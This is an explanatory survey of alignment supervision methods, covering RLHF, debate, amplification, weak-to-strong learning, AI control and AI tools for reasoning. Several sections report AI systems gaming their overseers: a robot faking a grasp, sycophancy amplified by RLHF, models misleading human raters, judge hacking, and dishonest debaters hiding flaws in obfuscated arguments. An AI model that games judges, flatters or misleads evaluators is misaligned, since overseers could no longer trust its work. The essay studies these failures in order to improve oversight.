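# Alignment strategies that take human judgement as fixed and strategies that rely on improving it

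## The supervision problem and two ways to answer it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of its methods rely on an overseer, the person or group whose judgement developers use to train, approve or correct a system. The supervision problem arises when the system knows more than its overseer or works faster than the overseer can follow, because the overseer's approval is then weak evidence that the work is sound. Some researchers respond by designing supervision around the judgement people already have. Others want to improve that judgement through AI tools, training or changes to human intelligence.

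### Training on human ratings

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of the standard technique, which the company developed with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm used these choices to fit a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, and the robot learned to score well on it. Training needed about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The method suits a backflip because people can easily recognise one but struggle to specify it in code.

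If evaluators misjudge a behaviour, the method can reinforce their mistake. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then drew thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which made the judgement easier without making the evaluators more skilled.

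Chatbot developers use the same recipe under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score r for each answer, usually on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for small β, the change in how often any trait appears is roughly β times the covariance between that trait and the reward. If a small bias among raters means that answers endorsing a user's mistake receive slightly more reward on average than answers correcting it, training makes endorsement more common.

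To see how often this condition holds, they used factual questions in which the user signals a false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger batches increased endorsement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimisation magnifies whatever preference the raters have, so it makes a model more truthful where they reliably favour the truth.

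A commercial product followed this pattern in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among the likely causes, although the update combined several changes and the company did not isolate the effect of any one. Before release, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

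Researchers disagree more about whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead careful evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a human rates it correct, and the automatic score that replaces human ratings during training. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, allowing ten minutes per program. After training on a general-purpose reward model, approval of the passage answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

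Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious faults in the code. The reward model was never given the passage that the answers were about, and the model in training was given a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. After they repaired both faults, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the effect sizes that Wen and colleagues reported are probably too large. The critique also suggests that training on approval can teach a model to be right when the model and its judge both have the information they need. Trouble is more likely when the judge lacks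 that information, which is the case the supervision problem concerns.

Experiments with AI judges show the failure more starkly. In the work of Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a solution sheet, and trained on the verdicts. Its acceptance rate climbed from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. This is judge hacking: the model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The possible damage has a simple ceiling. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

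acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is nearly always right leaves little room for its judge to be fooled. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning restored, the gap between acceptance and accuracy fell from 0.74 to around 0.1. The exposure is therefore greatest on tasks where the system often fails and the judge cannot tell.

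### The safety reviewer

A safety reviewer at an AI company or a regulator might have to accept or reject an argument, written by an AI system, that a new model is safe to release. The argument is long and fluent, and it cites hundreds of tests, few of which the reviewer has time to repeat. Wrongly accepting it could put a dangerous system into use. But the reviewer can't just reject every argument, because the job is to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

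Engineers call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a particular use in a particular setting. An AI-written case could be compelling without being valid, and RLHF selects for the qualities that make an argument compelling.

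People already do a version of this job on documents that companies publish. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was very low. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about use of the model had too small a sample and questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the level of risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. The reviewers had only limited contact with the developer. METR found real weaknesses in Anthropic's report through ordinary critical reading,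 so reviewing is not hopeless at present.

AI systems have begun to take part in supervision. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of the company's next risk report. Claude finished in 24 minutes. Its review opened by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models, and it made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One concerned an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about the model's alignment. The company had redacted the incident entirely, so outside readers could not check that judgement.

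The essay *Automation collapse* distinguishes two ways of dividing safety work between people and AI. In the first, people write the overall safety scheme and let AI fill in details, confident that no single detail can undermine the whole. In the second, AI devises the scheme and people check the result, as the safety reviewer does in the example. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the possibility that people cannot efficiently judge a superhuman system's behaviour. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute described existing methods as inadequate even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

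### Changing the task or improving the reviewer

One response is to change the task so that the reviewer can do it. In Zhou's experiments, an AI judge told to recompute each problem still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A human equivalent would be to have the safety reviewer write down an estimate of the danger from the raw evidence before reading the argument.

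The remedy is limited by the judge's own ability. Zhou states that a judge who answers independently and accepts only a matching answer will wrongly accept no more often than it would get the problem wrong alone. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it would wrongly accept at most about 7% of the time. For a reviewer who would be wrong half the time, that limit rises to 50%. When the question is whether a new model is safe, there may be no agreed way to work out an answer from the raw evidence.

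A more restrictive version keeps AI away from work that people cannot judge. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues for aligning systems on simpler behaviours that unaided people feel competent to assess, and against building, for instance, an AI chief executive. One reply to the essay was that the danger comes from a system's capabilities, whatever job it is given, so a norm limiting its tasks would leave the main risk in place. AI control starts from that worry and adds safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the system is working against its overseers.

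The other response is to improve the reviewer, on the grounds that better judges are harder to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how much harder. A small model was trained on school mathematics against AI judges of three sizes from one family, each set to pass 80% of correct answers at the start. Over the course of training, the share of wrong answers accepted by the smallest judge rose from 45% to 99%, and the middle one's rose from 27% to 86%. Even the largest, which held up best, went from 16% to 47%. Size did not reliably predict quality, because judges about as large as the best one, from two other families, ended at 76% and 89%.

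These results come from language models grading arithmetic, and they apply to people only by analogy. Human judgement could be improved through training, AI tools that help people reason and deliberate, or, in the longer term, biological enhancement of intelligence. Augmentation means any deliberate improvement in human judgement.

Most researchers who design for people as they are treat human ability as fixed for planning purposes, because they do not want a safety plan to depend on an improvement that may arrive late or not at all. Few researchers claim that people cannot improve, and many who plan this way would welcome improvement. Wen and colleagues, for example, documented how evaluators fail and then called for more research on assisting them. The disagreement is about which assumptions are safe to plan on and where effort should go first.

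Scalable oversight lies between the two responses. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, defines it as techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks, and says the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers. Task decomposition splits a job into pieces that are easier to check. Recursive reward modelling uses one AI to help people evaluate another, for example by pointing out errors. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it learns the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

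Help of this kind improves one decision at a time. The safety reviewer may reach a better verdict with an AI critic and be no more capable without it afterwards, but the method has still succeeded. It still depends on the person, since *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes good human input among the things debate requires. It also depends on the assistant, which *Quick thoughts* calls a chicken-and-egg problem because the argument that a new system is safe rests on the safety of the system that helped to check it.

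### Three meanings of "wiser"

Much of the dispute over improving overseers comes from using "wiser" for three different things.

Assisted accuracy is how often a person judges correctly while an AI is helping. It is the easiest to measure, because researchers can pick questions with known answers and count how many the person gets right. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts, critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems. Assisted accuracy also improves when a reviewer rejects a bad safety case because an assistant spotted the gap in it.

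Retained skill is how well a person performs once the assistant is gone, and it can fall while assisted accuracy rises. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moment it fails. People who approve an AI agent's requests all day also stop reading them closely, and Mitchell and her colleagues warn that such careless approvals can feed back into training. Their position paper draws on many kinds of automation. Its remedies include deliberate pauses in the interface, rotating staff and exercises that preserve expertise, which in effect are augmentation through training and the design of work.

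Judgement about ends is the ability to decide well what to want and what to aim for. Once the facts are in, the safety reviewer needs it to decide how much risk is worth running, for what benefit, and who should bear it. Such questions have no answer key, so progress is hard to recognise. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model trained on moral arguments, with an AI judge supplying the reward, became more decisive without showing better judgement. On arguments written by people, the judge's overall preferences had agreed most often with its preferences about rhetoric. A person or committee could likewise grow more confident and articulate with no way to tell whether their decisions had improved.

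People often cite evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for another. A trial in which assisted reviewers catch more errors does not show whether they could catch an error made by the assistant, and a finding that skills fade does not refute the trial. The strategies also depend on different abilities. A plan in which a trustworthy assistant is always available can rely on assisted accuracy. A plan that has to work even when the assistant is faulty needs retained skill, and any plan that leaves people to choose what AI is for depends on their judgement about ends.

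| Strategy | What people must do | Improvement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Tell a correct answer from a convincing one, unaided | None |
| Keeping AI to tasks people can judge | Know the limits of their competence and agree to respect them | None |
| AI control | Set limits on the system and act on warnings | None |
| Task decomposition | Check small pieces whose results add up to the whole | None |
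| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supply labels good enough to convey the intended task | None |
| Recursive reward modelling | Weigh an AI's criticisms, including invented ones | Assisted accuracy |
| Debate | Pick the better-supported side | Assisted accuracy |
| Training and work design for overseers | Keep practising and stay attentive | Retained skill |
| AI tools for reasoning and deliberation | Use the tools to think better about facts and aims | Assisted accuracy at least; judgement about ends in the ambitious versions |
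| Biological enhancement | Become more intelligent, over years or generations | Lasting ability, with better judgement about ends hoped for |

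## Designing oversight for people as they are

Plans that take human judgement as fixed have a practical advantage, because a developer can adopt them without first making voters, regulators or its own staff wiser, which it could not do in time. A company can switch to a new training method with the raters it already employs. The task is then to turn questions that people cannot judge into questions that they can, which is how UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said he hoped that every answer people rely on would ultimately rest on something a person fully understood.

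Researchers can also test such methods now, because the people who will do the judging already exist. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments in which human experts play the parts of future AI systems. They thought some of the findings would stay useful even if AI developers changed their methods: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* proposes another design, which uses tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. Non-specialists attempt these tasks with the AI's help, and researchers check their answers against the specialists'.

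A method tested in this way can fail visibly. Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, since a method that fails on today's easy cases is unlikely to work when the AI is more capable. Outside the laboratory, failures may be much harder to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research under pressure to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and systems that share training data may all make them. Failures are therefore easiest to see where someone knows the right answer independently.

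### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI debaters. Both answer the same question, possibly with the same answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and the other debater loses. The system trains by playing against itself, as earlier programs did to master Go, and after training it can answer questions without a debate. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and decide most of the training debates.

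"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a user who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the user's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

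The judge never sees a full list of considerations. But training rewards Alice for winning, so if she had a stronger objection than the passport, she should have used it. A single line of argument between two strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the lines they left out, just as one game between two professionals helps an amateur guess which is the better player.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not in others.

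### Halving a thousand steps

Debate can shorten a long argument by narrowing the disagreement. Suppose a ledger lists 1,000 payments into and out of an account. Alice claims a final balance that is £10 too high, Bob disputes it, and the judge has time to check one payment. In each round, Alice states the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. The mistake lies in the second half if Bob accepts her figure and in the first half if he rejects it.

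| Round | Alice states the balance after payment | Bob's response | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Accepts | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Rejects | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Accepts | 626–750 |
| 4 | 687 | Accepts | 688–750 |
| 5 | 718 | Accepts | 719–750 |
| 6 | 734 | Rejects | 719–734 |
| 7 | 726 | Accepts | 727–734 |
| 8 | 730 | Rejects | 727–730 |
| 9 | 728 | Accepts | 729–730 |
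| 10 | 729 | Rejects | 729 |

Both debaters now agree that the account held £4,210 after payment 728. The ledger shows payment 729 as a £45 withdrawal. Alice says that this left £4,175 and Bob says £4,165, so the judge does one subtraction and Bob wins. Alice had to make a mistake somewhere in the ledger, though she could choose where. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so a million payments would take about twenty rounds.

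The game works because the judge can trust the ledger entry and each payment has one definite result. It also requires Bob to know the correct balance at every midpoint.

### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, to compare debate with simpler kinds of supervision. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers each question by itself, it can solve the problems in the class P.

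Suppose instead that an AI proposes a solution x and H only has to check it. The answer to q is then yes if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

This reaches the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, as with a large Sudoku. Training on human ratings corresponds to this level, because people have to recognise a good answer but don't have to be able to find it.

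An opponent who can make any reply, y, changes the condition to

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice now wins only if her argument survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on turns. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

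Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate gives the right answer with a suitable polynomial-time judge. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. They presented the result as an analogy showing that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what a strong system can learn. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a measure of the judge's workload, the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, which can be small even for complex tasks.

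The 2018 paper also contained a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name a false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, a protection that most real arguments lack.

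### Amplification, reward modelling and learning from weak labels

Iterated amplification relies on cooperation rather than the competition used in debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. In one version, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person answers a question and may consult a model, M. Developers train M to imitate the answers that the person and the model produce together, then give the person the improved model and repeat. If the person asks the model ten subquestions each time, after three rounds a single answer from M can stand for up to a thousand smaller ones.

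The person has to divide the problem without leaving out anything important and combine the partial answers correctly, but never has to solve the whole problem. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this with factored cognition, in which people split a difficult task into pieces that each of them can manage. Some knowledge may be harder to divide, such as an experienced engineer's sense that a design is unsafe. Christiano and colleagues showed that the training process could learn complex behaviours in algorithmic tasks, where the rules for dividing a problem are clear.

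*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar idea to ratings. People first train a simple assistant on their unaided feedback. It then helps them rate a more capable system, which can help them rate the next. For a safety case, the first assistant might check whether the figures in the text match the test records, and a later one might assess whether a whole section supports its conclusion. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), each level relies on feedback from the level below. People must therefore judge the first assistant correctly without help, and must still form a sound overall opinion of the final system's work.

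A mistake in an early AI assistant can carry over into every later one. As a safeguard, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests releasing a system only if unaided people and people with AI help both conclude that it is safe. Unaided people could then veto a faulty assistant's approval. But they would also block safe systems that they could not verify themselves, which limits how far this arrangement can extend human supervision.

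Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, relies less on the person during training and more afterwards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Burns and colleagues in which weak models brought out strong abilities in more capable ones. *EnsemW2S* (2024) refines this approach by training several weak models only on examples at a human level of difficulty, then combining their outputs to supervise a stronger model on harder material. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

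The people who write the labels must be right often enough, and must avoid errors so regular that the model learns them as part of the task. They must then predict how the model will behave on work that nobody can check, because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, they cannot measure its performance there directly. On every example that people can check, a model that has learned to do what they want may behave identically to one that has learned to do what they would approve of.

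### Obfuscated arguments

In the ledger game, Bob could find the mistake because he could add up the payments himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often cannot find the mistake in an argument. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions, and had designed new rules to close several loopholes. For instance, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous phrase and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can ask the copy what it meant. But they found no remedy for arguments in which both debaters know there is a mistake and neither can find it.

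They illustrated the problem with a very large product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two smaller claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater cannot reliably tell which to challenge without finding the factors, which neither debater can do. The same problem recurs each time the dishonest debater splits a claim again.

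A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise. Barnes and Christiano described a general method for building them. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, builds on it and repeats the process. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has some false premises to argue from, and nobody needs to know which they are.

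Now suppose that a 1,000-step argument contains one false step at an unknown place. If Bob has to guess which half to challenge in each of ten rounds, he reaches the false step about once in a thousand debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a sound step and sides with Alice. The judge cannot solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says he suspects a hidden mistake, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

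The problem removes much of the advantage the theory had promised. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that debater can verify. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a relative of NP in which the judge checks a written proof and may use randomness. They saw the same limit in amplification, which also relies on someone finding the flaws in a large tree of smaller claims.

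They also noticed that experts know a lot that they cannot easily prove to a layperson. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. In two honest arguments they mapped out, less than half of the tree already contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

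### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered an early answer to obfuscation. In its version of debate, an honest debater can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. An AI that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every part of it works. People would still check only a little of the documentation, but for many tasks producing it could take too much work to be practical.

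*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more for a larger error.

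Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error she can exploit shrinks to about one point. A flaw that nobody can find therefore gives Alice almost no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always produce probabilities good enough to limit Alice's average gains, using a bounded multiple of her computing effort. The bound on that multiple grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice has to keep the number of subclaims small.

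The price is that some correct arguments lose. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then stability requires

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ, even if the errors tend to occur together. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, then a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. With a 3% chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most a 12% chance of changing. For a proof with 1,000 steps that are all essential, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error at each step is enough to leave no guarantee at all.

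When Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether or not its conclusion is true. The method therefore errs towards caution, and a company with a sound but unstable safety case would have to find a more stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked, which supports the claim that developers can see when this family of methods fails. But they assumed that the human's final judgement is correct, so the score would not reveal mistakes that the judges make consistently. An early version of the theory also defined stability wrongly, and its main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors later found and fixed.

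The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen designed a simpler game for the same kinds of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the version by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in which Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when no more than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random from those she counts as supportive, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she misdescribed. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could remove the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

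The saving grows with the depth of the argument. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 final claims. If every level has a two-thirds majority, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, and about 300 debates would expose a dishonest Alice 99% of the time. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee held only on average, and the strategy Bob needed could depend in complicated ways on Alice's.

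Li and colleagues then proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers about which nothing else is known. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge, such as which questions they tend to get wrong. Researchers who design for people as they are therefore have a theoretical reason to study how people judge.

Combining evidence remains a practical difficulty even for stable arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to do this when the pieces of evidence are correlated. Twenty safety tests that share a faulty assumption may deserve little more weight than one test, but a judge who sees only one at a time could easily give each full weight.

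### Finding out how well people judge

"AI safety via debate" (2018) had already raised the possibility that judges would believe what they wanted to hear. People show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Judges must also follow an unfamiliar rule, under which refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win. They may be tempted to forgive a debater's misleading argument because another of that debater's arguments moved them.

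Irving and Askell treated the quality of human judges as a question for experiment. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a bias once someone points it out may reach better answers than they could alone, but a judge who welcomes biased arguments will train the debaters to supply them. Debate may work only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above it. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If three judges err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

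One proposal is to select and train people who judge unusually well, called superjudges. It is modelled on the Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also helped forecasters in general, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. It is less certain whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another. Researchers can pick good judges only by testing them on questions with known answers, but the most important debates will concern questions to which nobody knows the answer, so the skill would have to carry over.

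At the time, AI systems could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell tried the method with people in every role. In one game, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge could see only the single pixel that each debater could reveal at the end. In informal play the honest debater usually won. But in a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not realise it. In a second debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the rules of the debate matter as well as the judge's ability.

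Experiments with AI debaters have since begun. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges became more accurate after debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model through debate made it less prone to exploit a weaker AI judge.

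Irving and Askell do not treat human ability as strictly fixed, since choosing and training judges is a modest form of augmentation. They would improve a limited group of people, possibly tens of thousands, for one task. If no judge proves good enough for some questions, their fallback is to stop AI systems from pretending to answer them. They also hope that debate could work for judges whose values are not fully consistent, since a judge can find one argument more convincing than another without having a coherent philosophy.

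Another option is to design the debate to withstand some human errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people answer at most a small fraction, ε, of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob overrules.

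Irving pointed out a weakness in the assumption. Even if people err on few of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions that they usually get wrong. An error-tolerant design still has to estimate the error rate of human judges, and Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure this rate, ε, when many of the questions that matter have no known answers. One reply to Dai was that larger teams of experts, given more time, could sometimes provide a more accurate standard. Failing that, developers might set ε as high as they can while the system still does useful work, a choice that the discussion of the post openly describes as based on competitiveness and not on safety.

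### Planning for a hostile system

Debate and related methods are meant to train systems that people can trust. AI control is meant for cases where training has produced a hostile system and nobody has noticed, so its proponents give little weight to the system's assurances. They also assume that trusted human attention is scarce. AI systems in a large company can produce far more work than its trustworthy staff could read, so people have to concentrate on the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

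This approach still requires someone to decide which harms are serious enough to guard against, recognise a real warning among many false ones, and have the authority to stop a valuable system. The safeguards also have to hold against whatever the system can do. People can estimate what it can do with some confidence while its abilities are limited, but with much less once it is far more capable than they are. Many proponents of AI control therefore see it as a way to reduce the danger temporarily, while researchers look for methods that would justify trusting more capable systems.

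## Using AI to improve how people reason and deliberate

Oversight methods help people judge an AI system's work, but people must still decide how to act on that judgement, such as whether to release a new model. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists larger decisions in *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), including how to manage misaligned systems, whether to grant AI systems rights and how to divide the resources of the cosmos.

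Forethought's researchers are among the main advocates of AI for epistemics, which means building AI tools that help people find out what is true and decide well. It aims to help more people than debate, which needs a limited number of good judges, because voters, officials and company directors will all have a part in choices about AI. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares developing AI without such help to opening the airlock on an unknown planet, where anyone who survives does so through luck rather than wisdom.

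### The case for starting early

Lukas Finnveden set out much of the argument in two essays for Forethought. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". Hardly anyone with power wants AI systems to seize control, so a takeover would probably happen because people had underestimated the danger. Finnveden wrote that he would more than halve his estimate of the risk if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He thinks the same reasoning applies to most of the risk of human extinction.

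That estimate is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people who understand a danger can act on it. Two companies may both see that racing is reckless and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop. Forethought's researchers accept this, and their designs include tools for negotiating agreements and checking that the parties keep them.

Finnveden argues in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that this work should not wait for later AI systems, even if they would give better advice, because AI might become able to cause these problems before it can analyse them. He therefore favours speeding up AI's usefulness for understanding the world, through forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy, relative to its usefulness for building technology. Progress may not come in that order by itself, because people building technology usually get quick feedback and can rely on precise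 mathematical models, while people trying to understand a political situation have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for bias. Finnveden suspects that putting understanding first would be safer, but he is not confident of it.

The other reason for haste is that early choices may be hard to reverse, because people whose tools mislead them may not recognise better ones. Trust also takes years to earn, so an organisation that wants people to rely on it in a crisis has to start building its record well beforehand. Finnveden adds that opponents in a dispute might agree to respect an AI method before either knows which side it will favour. Once the method has contradicted one side, that side has a reason to deny that it is reliable.

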